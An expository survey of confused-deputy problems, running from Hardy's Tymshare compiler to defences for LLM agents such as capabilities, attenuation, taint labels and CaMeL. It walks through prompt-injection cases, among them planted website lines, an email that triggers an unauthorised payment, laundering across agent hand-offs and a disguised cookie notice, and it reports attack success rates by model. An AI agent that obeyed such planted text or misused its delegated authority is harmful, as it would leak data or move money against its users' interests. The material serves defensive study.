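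### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for it to write debugging information to.

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and it recorded which language features people used, in a file there called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

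The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with rights to that directory might legitimately want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. The system's rules for opening a file had already grown complicated, with fourteen "ands"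 and "ors".

According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence. It should have used the user's rights for the debugging output and the licence's rights for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two. That would have stopped the request for BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files.

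### Joining the name to the right

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A program that asks Unix to open a file supplies the file's name but no evidence that it may open the file. Unix decides whether to allow the request by checking the permissions of the account running the program. Miller and colleagues compare this to a building where nobody carries keys and each door opens by itself for the right people.

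Unix and many other systems record permissions in access lists, which state who may use each file and how. A more careful list would not have solved Hardy's problem. Tymshare could have taken away the compiler's right to write to BILL, but the compiler needed to write to STAT to do its job. A user could then have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics instead. With access lists, the compiler gets a file's name from the user and the right to write to it from its own licence, and nothing connects the two.

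A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants specific rights to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output passes it another for the output file. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name doesn't grant one. The compiler uses each capability only for the output it came with, so it never has to work out whether a file name is dangerous.

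Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but he reports that systems built on them were usually smaller than those with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. He was not a neutral judge, since he was the senior architect at Key Logic, which made such a system.

The assistant in the customer list example resembles the compiler before the repair. The orchestrator names a table, and the assistant can read it through its own account, whatever the employee's rights are. In a capability design, the database agent would have no standing access to the customer table. It would receive a capability with each request, and the employee's login would supply capabilities only for tables that the employee may export.

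### Whether a company can take a capability back

A long-standing objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them. Removing a name from an access list ends that person's access, but whoever holds a capability can use it. If employees could keep their capabilities after resigning, capabilities would be worse than the access lists they replaced.

Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can take the token itself back, but show how to make it useless. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a resource. She keeps her own capability and gives him one for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the resource. She also keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. When she uses it, Bob still has his token, but it no longer gives him access to the resource. Anyone Bob shared it with loses access at the same moment. The method dates from 1974,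 and later systems reduced the delay the forwarder adds by storing where each one led.

A company could set up a forwarder for each employee and switch it off when they resign, which would also cut off any subagent still working on that employee's tasks. But the company has to set up the forwarder before it hands out access, and switching it off can't recall a file that has already been sent out.

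A related objection is that capabilities spread uncontrollably, because anyone who has one can copy it to someone else. Miller and colleagues reply that this is true only where programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data, and a program can pass a capability only to another program that it already has a capability to reach. Language models make the objection more serious. If a developer puts a capability into a model's context as ordinary text, a planted instruction could lead the model to include it in an email. The surrounding program should therefore hold the capabilities, or tie each one to a particular agent so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

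### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a confused deputy without mentioning compilers or files. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as "write", and r is a resource, such as BILL. Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a person or program p has. A user U and a deputy D produce a confused deputy when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege,
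2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it,
3. U sends a request to D, and
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of the request.

The four conditions fit the case of BILL, but they also fit some harmless cases. A user who runs the compiler causes it to write to STAT, which the user may not do directly. A customer who pays through an online payment service causes it to move money in ways the customer couldn't. Gallo therefore refines the definition so that a confused deputy acts on a target chosen by the request, in a way the requester was not entitled to bance about. Writing to STAT is the compiler's own housekeeping, because the user's request didn't choose that file. The payment is legitimate delegation, because the customer was entitled to cause it.

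Any useful assistant needs this refinement. An employee might be entitled to know the average salary in a department but not what each colleague earns. An assistant has to read every salary to calculate the average, so it must use a right the employee lacks, and that is fine. With the refinement, the definition can't settle cases by itself, because someone at the company has to decide what each person may cause and write it down in a form a program can check.

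### Confused deputies that capabilities miss

Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack, even among ordinary programs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk built a small programming language to find out which attacks capabilities fail to stop (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, 2016). They counted a program as safe if, for every protected location, the attacker either has no influence on what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly.

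Capabilities stopped the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the location, but not attacks in which the attacker influences only what the deputy writes to a protected location it already has the right to write to. In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker can't, and the attack succeeds without anyone passing the program a capability it shouldn't have. They proved that capabilities prevent all such attacks if trusted programs never hold capabilities for the protected locations, but concede that this condition would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. As an alternative, they analyse tracking where each value came from.

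An assistant that updates customer records from incoming emails is in the same position as that trusted program. It needs write access to the records, and the email senders influence what it writes.

A programmer can also undo this protection. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion among capability researchers, Karp (2026) asked whether a capability system could contain a confused deputy, and William Leslie replied that it could. A deputy can store its capabilities in a table and let the client pick one by name, which separates the name from the right again, as at Tymshare. Mark Miller, the first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, added that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities, but that many normal programs don't meet this strict condition. He thought most of those programs were probably safe anyway, though that argument couldn't prove it.

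### From compilers to agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern version of Hardy's story. An employee asks an AI agent to show all employee salaries. The employee cannot access the human resources database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. All four of Gallo's conditions hold, and no company would say this employee was entitled to cause the result.

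Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure of "source authorization", one of four properties they require of a secure action. But their formula for that property requires only that an instruction come from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user. This employee has logged in, so the instruction would pass. A system needs a separate check on what the employee may read. Their framework covers a single agent acting for a single user and leaves open how permissions should carry over when one agent delegates to another.

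Agents are harder to protect than compilers. A compiler reads the output file's name from a fixed place in a command, so its programmers know which part of the input the user controls. An agent reads free text, in which an attacker's words can be mixed with the user's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of everything it has read. An agent may therefore ignore a planted instruction in testing and follow the same instruction later.

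An agent can also hold more kinds of authority at once than Hardy's compiler, which had two. It might have its own service account, a token from the user and separate permissions for each tool, all available while it reads text from strangers. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify which program is calling, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call.

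Finally, agents choose many of the details. At Tymshare, a person typed the name BILL, but an agent asked to "pay the outstanding invoice" decides which invoice, which account and how much, based on what it has read. Gallo compares these values to the file name in Hardy's story. The capability solution relied on requesters handing over a token for the resource they named, but here the requester may not have named one. If a developer gives the agent a collection of capabilities to choose from, the result is much like Leslie's table.

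In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, so the risk of confusing them will remain. He recommends limiting a system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model.

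Hardy's solution is still relevant. As Mark Miller pointed out in the mailing-list discussion, a confused deputy attack has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. The compiler carried out its instructions perfectly. Capabilities limit what a request can achieve, so they can also help when the deputy is a model that often misunderstands requests.

David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read the printer's website would then have only the printer's rights, which don't include access to the customer list, so the planted line on the website would achieve nothing. But the rule would also block the assistant if the marketing manager had asked it to read the site for the delivery address and then send the list there.

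### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, which pass a model's tool calls to the programs that carry them out. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined public source code to find out what happens between a model requesting an action and the action taking effect. The code came from LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company.

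The paper's title uses "capability" in a different sense from Hardy's. A "capability gate" controls which tools an agent can use. All three products had one, but by default none of them checked whether a call was allowed with the specific values the model supplied. An agent permitted to issue refunds could therefore request a refund of any amount to any account, as long as the request was in the right format.

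LangChain and LlamaIndex look up a tool in a table by the name the model supplies, then run it with the model's values. This is close to the table Leslie warned about, and the model choosing from it may have read an attacker's text. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the types of action and the scope of the account key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model chooses. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's servers, which may check more. Developers can also add their own checks or require human approval, so the finding applies only when they don't.

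To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The framework carried it out on a simulated payment system, and a similar test worked in LlamaIndex. Because the call was written in advance, this shows how the frameworks handle a bad request, not how often models make one. A separate set of tests on 27 models gives some idea of how often they do. When planted text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

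Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each call against rules written by the business. The tool must be on a list, restricted values such as account numbers must be on lists of their own, and payments must be under a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate refuses any call that the rules don't cover or that causes an error.

ScopeGate refused the change of payout account and all 48 calls in a set designed to evade it, including some with invisible characters in a name. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that can pass an ordinary check against the ceiling. In another test, a model acting as the attacker learned the reason for each refusal and tried again, up to 40 times. It attempted 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

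ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test with two models, but ten calls are too few to show that it rarely refuses them. A gate that refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row.

The design works only if its lists and limits never come from anything a model has written, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt those rules. In the customer list example, the orchestrator must not be able to add an address to the list of approved recipients.

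ScopeGate is not a capability system in Hardy's sense, and it might not stop the salary request. The published procedure checks the tool and its values, but not which person the agent is working for. If the agent may query salaries on behalf of the payroll department, ScopeGate would allow the same query on behalf of anyone, unless the company loaded different rules for each user.

### Authority and purpose

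All these checks concern authority, but a request can be wrong in other ways. Suppose the departing employee works in sales and is authorized to export the customer list and to email files outside the company. The company allows this so that its staff can serve customers, not take the list to a competitor.

| | The purpose is permitted | The purpose is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **The requester has the authority** | The marketing manager sends the list to the approved printer. Capabilities allow it. | The departing employee sends the list to a new employer. Capabilities allow it. |
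| **The requester lacks the authority** | A new payroll clerk needs the salary table for an assigned report, but has no access yet. Capabilities stop it. | An employee asks for colleagues' salaries out of curiosity. Capabilities stop it. |

Capabilities separate requests by the requester's authority (the rows of the table) but not by purpose (the columns). They would have protected Tymshare's billing records, and they would block the salary request however innocently an orchestrator rephrased it. They would also block the payroll clerk's request, even though its purpose is good. That is usually acceptable, because the clerk can ask for access and someone can decide whether to grant it.

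The departing employee's request gets through because every part of it is authorised. The employee hands over a valid capability for the customer table and another for sending mail, and the subagents use both as intended. Every deputy in the chain acts for someone entitled to make the request.

Capabilities do not record purpose in the sense of a person's private plan, such as the departing employee's. Miller and colleagues use the word in a different sense when they describe the compiler's mistake as using its authority over BILL "for the wrong purpose". They mean the job that a particular right was given for, such as recording bills or storing debugging output, which a program can track by attaching each capability to its job.

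Siu and colleagues describe a similar problem that starts with the agent instead of the user. A cooking assistant has permission to read the user's medical records. When asked only to suggest recipes, it searches the records for dietary restrictions, though the task doesn't call for that. They note that defences which separate programs by privilege can't tell proper from improper uses of the same privilege.

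The planted line on the printer's website could belong in either row. A capability check can stop the request if the system treats the attacker as its source, because the request then lacks authority. If the system instead treats the line as part of the marketing manager's request, the line inherits the manager's authority and passes the check. The outcome depends on whether the system still has a record of where the line came from when the mail agent acts.

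### How far narrower grants go

A company can block some requests made for forbidden purposes by granting narrower permissions. An employee allowed to "email files outside the company" can send the customer list to the printer, but also to their new employer, a competitor. If the employee can send the list only to approved recipients, an ordinary permission check could stop them from sending it to the competitor, without anyone having to guess why they tried. Someone still has to judge purpose, but does so earlier, when approving the printer's address.

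*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits each grant to a purpose, certain types of data, certain operations and certain destinations. The limits come from a template for the task, the company's rules or the user's confirmation. A program outside the model checks every proposed action against these limits. For example, an agent summarizing a confidential contract could send the summary to the user, but not to an outside address mentioned in the contract.

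In tests with planted instructions, two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those actions. In 90 runs of longer conversations, it reduced the leak rate from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks. The system blocks any transfer outside the grant, so the remaining leaks presumably went through channels the grant allowed.

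Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if outsiders can see what arrives at an authorised destination, a capability check that ignores the content and amount of the data can't prevent leaks to that destination. The printer is such a destination. If the departing employee has a friend there, the request could name an approved recipient and an approved type of data, and the check would allow it.

The "purpose" in a DelegateGuard grant is also only a label, such as "summarise contract". The program checks that an action's label falls under the one in the grant, and Tran-Truong and colleagues say that it doesn't infer intent from text. This check can keep an agent from using a contract-summary grant to update the customer database, but it can't detect whether the person who asked for the summary plans to misuse it.

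Grants can also be narrow in time. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new capability for each tool call that its rules allow. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent has to state the payment's purpose, which must be on a list. Because the model supplies the purpose, the paper doesn't treat it as evidence of good behaviour. The requirement only stops an agent from using a permission issued for one stated purpose to do something else.

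Narrow grants alone would not stop an attacker who changes the recipient of an otherwise legitimate payment, so AgentCap also checks whether the recipient came from a trusted source. On two public tests of planted instructions, with 949 and 1,054 attacks, it reduced the attack success rate for both models tried, and to zero for GPT-5.4. Under attack, the agents completed the user's task at a rate within 4.18 percentage points of their rate without AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules for one of these tests by going through its tools one by one, and a company with thousands of tools and changing tasks might not do this as well. In both tests the attacker was an outsider with no authority, so the results don't show how well AgentCap would work against a user like the departing employee.

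A short time limit would do little to stop this employee, since exporting and sending a list takes seconds. Ending access on resignation would help only if the employee waited until then. A limit on the number of calls wouldn't help, because one export can contain every customer. A limit on the number of records might help, since salespeople rarely need the whole list at once.

AgentCap can also forbid one session from holding certain capabilities together. A company could let an assistant read the customer table or send mail outside the company, but not do both in the same task. This would stop the departing employee. It would also stop the marketing manager unless the company made an exception for the printer.

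Each restriction of this kind replaces a judgment about motive with a condition that a program can check, such as whether an address is on a list. This works best when the forbidden purpose requires something visible and unusual, such as a competitor's address or a request for 40,000 records. It is much harder to write a rule that catches an employee who looks up customers one at a time and copies their details by hand. Tighter rules also block more honest requests, and a manager who has to approve dozens of exceptions a day may stop reviewing them carefully.

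For some requests, there is no permission to restrict. Many of the harmful requests in collections such as AdvBench ask only for text. A model can write instructions for a crime without opening anyone's files or spending anyone's money, and the user is as entitled as anyone else to ask it a question. Capabilities can limit what an agent does with the text afterwards, but whether the model should write it depends on what the user is likely to do with it. A classifier, a model trained to refuse or a person has to make that judgement. The same kind of judgement is needed when an employee sends an approved file to an approved address for a bad reason.

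## Carrying authority and origin along the chain

A permission check depends on who is asking, what that person may do and where the values in the request came from. If those facts exist only in the text that models pass to one another, any model in the chain can drop them. Some designs therefore keep them in a separate record, which ordinary code attaches to each request and models can't edit. A model can then reword the request without changing the rights or origin attached to it.

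### Rights that can only shrink

Under attenuation, whoever hands over a task passes on at most the rights they hold, and ideally only those the subtask needs. Gallo writes C₀ for the set of rights that comes with the original request and Cᵢ for the set at step i. Every hand-off must satisfy

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ,

so no agent in the chain can have a right that the original request lacked. If one agent drops a right, every agent after it lacks that right too.

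The formula sets only an upper limit. An orchestrator can satisfy it by giving every subagent all of the orchestrator's rights, so someone still has to decide what each subtask needs. An orchestrator can narrow a grant with a macaroon, a token whose restrictions any holder can add to but nobody can remove. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests adding a time limit, a maximum number of uses or a permitted recipient before the orchestrator passes the macaroon to a subagent. This helps only if the service that receives the macaroon can interpret those restrictions.

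Services also describe rights in different terms. If a mail service has a single permission for both reading and sending, a right to read mail also becomes a right to send it. Gallo's model allows for a translation between one service's rights and another's, but takes that translation as given. A translation that is too broad would widen the grant while still satisfying the formula.

### Where a narrower grant stops the invoice payment

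In the invoice example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a request to summarise an inbox ends in a payment. The table compares the example's six steps with what would happen if each hand-off could only narrow the authority the user granted.

| Step | Without attenuation | With attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox. | The grant covers reading the inbox and nothing else. |
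| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message from a stranger. | The grant allows this. |
| 3 | The message asks for a payment. | The message can't add a right to the grant. |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent and drops the read-only limit. | The orchestrator has no payment right to pass on. |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. | The subagent's grant doesn't cover payments, so the tool refuses. |
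| 6 | The payment service can verify the caller but not that a stranger prompted the payment. | No payment reaches the service. |

The read-only limit disappears at step 4, which is also the earliest point where attenuation can stop the payment. If the orchestrator requests permission for the subagent to pay, the program that issues grants refuses. If the orchestrator tells the subagent to pay without requesting that permission, the attempt fails at step 5. In both cases, the payment is blocked even if the models are completely fooled.

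This works only if the system fixes the grant before the orchestrator reads the inbox, since a model that wrote the grant afterwards could include whatever the stranger asked for. The payment tool must also accept only the grant that came with the request. A finance subagent probably has its own credential, because its job is paying invoices, and if it can use that credential here, step 5 succeeds as before.

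### Tying a right to the request that caused its use

Many tokens work for anyone who has them. Others are tied to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. That protection doesn't help with the finance subagent in the example, which legitimately holds its own credential and uses it for a request that should never have led to a payment.

Gallo argues that no check based only on possession can catch this. Let o be an operation, r a resource and ℓ the chain of steps that led to the action. A possession check A ignores ℓ, so

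A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′)

for any two chains. It must give the same answer whether the subagent is paying because the head of accounts asked or because a stranger's email did.

Gallo's alternative, Proof-of-Continuity, requires each step to prove that it follows from the previous step and to hold no more rights than that step did. The subagent's own credential doesn't belong to the chain that began with the request for a summary, so the subagent can't use it there. It can still use the credential in a chain that began with a request to pay.

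This goes further than a macaroon, which can be used outside the request it was issued for unless someone adds a restriction to prevent this. It also extends what a capability does. A capability sent with a request and used only for that request already ties the right to its cause for one step, but an agent breaks that tie if it keeps the capability and uses it for something else.

Gallo proves that a system can't have all three of these: checks that ignore the chain, agents that hold rights of their own, and protection against confused deputies. Most companies need agents with their own rights, so Gallo gives up checks that ignore the chain.

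The result is a formal model, and Gallo leaves open how a step would prove its connection to the previous one. It also doesn't specify when an agent may start a new chain under its own authority. A stranger's email might persuade the finance subagent that the payment was routine housekeeping, and the subagent could then start a new chain with its own credential. In Hardy's compiler, the programmers had decided in advance which files were housekeeping. If the agent is a language model, the surrounding program would have to make that distinction, for instance by assigning every action taken while handling a request to that request's chain.

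### What existing systems provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked four widely used systems against eight requirements, including attenuation, revocation and enforcement outside the model. The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met several others. It did not require rights to shrink at each hand-off.

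The evidence varies in strength because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. Two of their tables are also inconsistent about how well MCP handles key replacement, revocation and audit records. The main finding is still plausible, because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and Mellafe Zuvic found a similar gap in an overlapping set of products.

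Macaroons can already narrow a grant, and other standards tie a token to its holder or make it expire quickly. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these features at every hand-off between agents, so they wrote a small program that does. It sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower token for each subtask and checks every call.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked subagent could reach all 8,100 actions when agents shared one broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the new program. In another test, the program rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 follows from the size of the grants the researchers chose. It shows that the program enforces narrow limits, but not that a company could set such narrow limits for real work. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product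 based on the same principles.

### Labels that survive a paraphrase

Attenuation would give less protection if the user had asked the assistant to pay the invoices as well as summarise them. The grant would then include payments, and the stranger's message could pass for one more invoice. The system needs a record of where the account number came from to tell that message apart from the other invoices.

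Taint labels provide such a record. They can mark data as untrusted, like the stranger's account number, or as restricted, like a trade secret. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, illustrate the second kind with a secret research project called Titan. An agent in the research department writes an internal log entry about fixing a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, which keeps customers informed, receives the log and announces the fix in an email to them. Each agent does its job properly, but only the research department's records show that nobody may mention Titan outside the company.

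Rewording makes the leak harder to catch. In Wu and Gong's example, a sentence about a bug in Project Titan's authentication becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A filter that searches for "Titan" finds nothing in either rewrite.

Wu and Gong define this loss formally. Let T(t) be the set of labels on a text t, and let φ be a rewrite, such as a summary or translation. The rewrite launders t when

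T(φ(t)) ⊊ T(t),

meaning that the new text has some of the old labels, or none, but not all of them. They call this semantic laundering, the name that Romanchuk and Bondar use for a claim that gains credibility without new evidence.

Wu and Gong have in mind rewrites that keep the meaning, but the formula also covers a rewriter that deletes the confidential part of a report, in which case the label should no longer apply. "Improved login security" is a borderline case, since it reveals neither the project nor the bug.

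To prevent laundering, Wu and Gong use a conservative rule under which any output inherits every label of its inputs:

T(output) = T(input₁) ∪ T(input₂) ∪ …

The rule bases labels on sources instead of wording, so paraphrasing cannot remove a label. In the customer list example, the exported file would carry a "customer records" label. The mail tool could then refuse to send it to anyone but approved recipients, such as the printer, even though the mail agent's instruction never mentions customers.

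### How well the labels worked

Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, gives each agent a companion program that intercepts its messages and tool calls. In the Titan case, the research agent's companion attaches a signed token to the log. Before the marketing agent can email customers, its companion checks with the research department's companion whether that item may go to an outside audience. The request is refused without telling the marketing department why, and the email is not sent.

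The researchers tested the system on 200 simulated workflows, 160 of which broke company policy. It caught 96% of the violations, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 judging each action without information from other departments and 48% for keyword rules. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that were correct, was 0.95. Without the tokens, the score fell to 0.53.

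F1 is a lenient measure here because violations made up 80% of the test. A system that blocked everything would score 0.89, above the 0.85 that GPT-5.4 achieved. The published figures imply that Distributed Sentinel wrongly blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, while the other two methods blocked none. The 24 professionals who reviewed a sample of Distributed Sentinel's decisions estimated that it would block fewer than 2% of legitimate operations, which looks optimistic.

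In a separate test, eight models acted as agents that had information only from their own departments. Without Distributed Sentinel, the share of risky cases in which they broke policy ranged from 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 97.5% (GPT-5.4-mini). With it, the range was 3.1% to 6.2%. Wu and Gong attribute the remaining violations to a small language model that identifies which company records a message refers to. Attaching the right labels therefore still depends on the message's wording, even though later rewording doesn't change them. Wu and Gong also assume that no attacker has taken control of an agent.

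### The cost of inheriting every label

Labels accumulate under the conservative rule. Suppose 5% of a company's documents carry a label that forbids sharing them outside. A summary of one randomly chosen document has a 5% chance of inheriting the label. The chance rises to 64% for a summary of 20 documents and 92% for 50. An assistant that writes new notes from old ones could soon have almost nothing it is allowed to send to a customer.

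The rule also applies regardless of how much of a source survives, so a count of the company's customers inherits the same label as the full list. Wu and Gong accept that the rule can cause false blocks, which they consider safer than missed violations. But staff who are constantly blocked by mistake may look for a way around the system.

A company can slow the build-up of labels by allowing certain steps to remove them, which security researchers call declassification. For example, an approved program could calculate a department's average salary and release the result without the "salary" label if the department is large enough. Ordinary code or a person has to make the decision to remove a label, because the original problem would return if a language model could decide that its own summary no longer needed one.

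### When a trusted tool passes on an untrusted claim

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested what happens when an agent's memory loses track of a claim's origin. The memory held a belief backed by four trusted observations, and an attacker tried to replace that belief by adding false observations. Each observation's trust level was the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for how confident it sounded, so confident wording could not make up for a poor source. This limit mattered because falsehoods phrased with authority scored 0.96 for confidence, while hedged ones scored 0.25.

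When the false claims came directly from a source with a trust score of 0.2, even 50 of them did not change the belief. But when the attacker sent the same claims through a tool the agent trusted, the memory gave them the tool's high score, and the attack success rate was 100%. When the memory used the original source's score instead, the rate fell to 0%.

These results come from simulations and a small coding assistant, where the memory started with the correct trust scores. Singh describes a way to track a claim's origin but did not build it. The 0% therefore shows how much this information helps when a system already has it. A real system would still have to obtain it, perhaps from a tool that mixes many sources in one answer.

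A memory that ignores false claims from an obscure website will also ignore true ones. When true corrections came from a source with a trust score of 0.3, the memory's accuracy averaged 54% with the cap on trust and 100% without it. In the noisiest condition, accuracy with the cap was 21%.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines labels with a restriction on what the planning model may read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and gives the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

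1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the chat messages to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns only a value of the expected type, here an email address.
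4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with who may read it. Anything derived from the address inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and are not tokens that grant a right, as Hardy's are.

Someone could plant a line in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's files. The quarantined model might treat it as an instruction, but can't call a tool or add a step to the program. It could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and only the policy in step 5 can stop the message from going there.

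CaMeL's protection reduces flexibility, because its planning model has to plan for every possibility in advance, while the requirements of many tasks only become clear along the way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 112 tasks in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialists. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

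CaMeL did worse in another comparison, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence. It stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of planted instructions, but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

### How secure agents can form an insecure chain

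CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a chain of CaMeL agents can fail even when each one is secure on its own. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator's planning model never receives the records, but its program inserts the summary into the message for a notification agent.

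The notification agent receives that message as its user request, so its planning model reads the whole text, including the planted instruction. The model writes a two-step program that sends the summary to Julie and then emails it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The interpreter had labelled the text correctly until the hand-off, when it became a trusted instruction.

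A proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every hand-off into two channels. One carries the instruction, which the next planning model reads, and the other carries data, which that model can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels on the data carry over to the next agent.

| Protection | Average attack success rate | Average change in completed tasks |
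|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points |

The attack rates come from a version of AgentDojo that the researchers divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The completion figures come from the 112 delegated tasks. For the two strongest models, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by only 0.85 points more than using CaMeL in each agent did.

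The average attack rates combine very different results for different models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapted to GPT-5.5 might do better. They switched off the policies in step 5, so the tests measured how well the design stops planted steps but not how well it stops altered values such as a false address.

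Fixed plans can also hide unintentional errors. In several tasks, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program had been written before the reply arrived, so it processed the substitute data as if it were what had been requested.

### Successors to CaMeL

Because CaMeL writes its plan in advance, a company can check the whole plan before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that does this by mapping every path the program could take and testing each path against rules about order. For example, a rule might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the system sends that path back to the planning model for repair.

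This could help with split tasks, since the plan puts the steps back together. A company could reject any plan that exports the customer table and then emails the file outside the company without an approval in between. Someone would have to think of the rule first, and the system may reject some safe plans because it treats loops cautiously.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the idea to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models.

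Attackers could still influence which branch an agent took. Most plans for web tasks include closing any cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Policies help little here because a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

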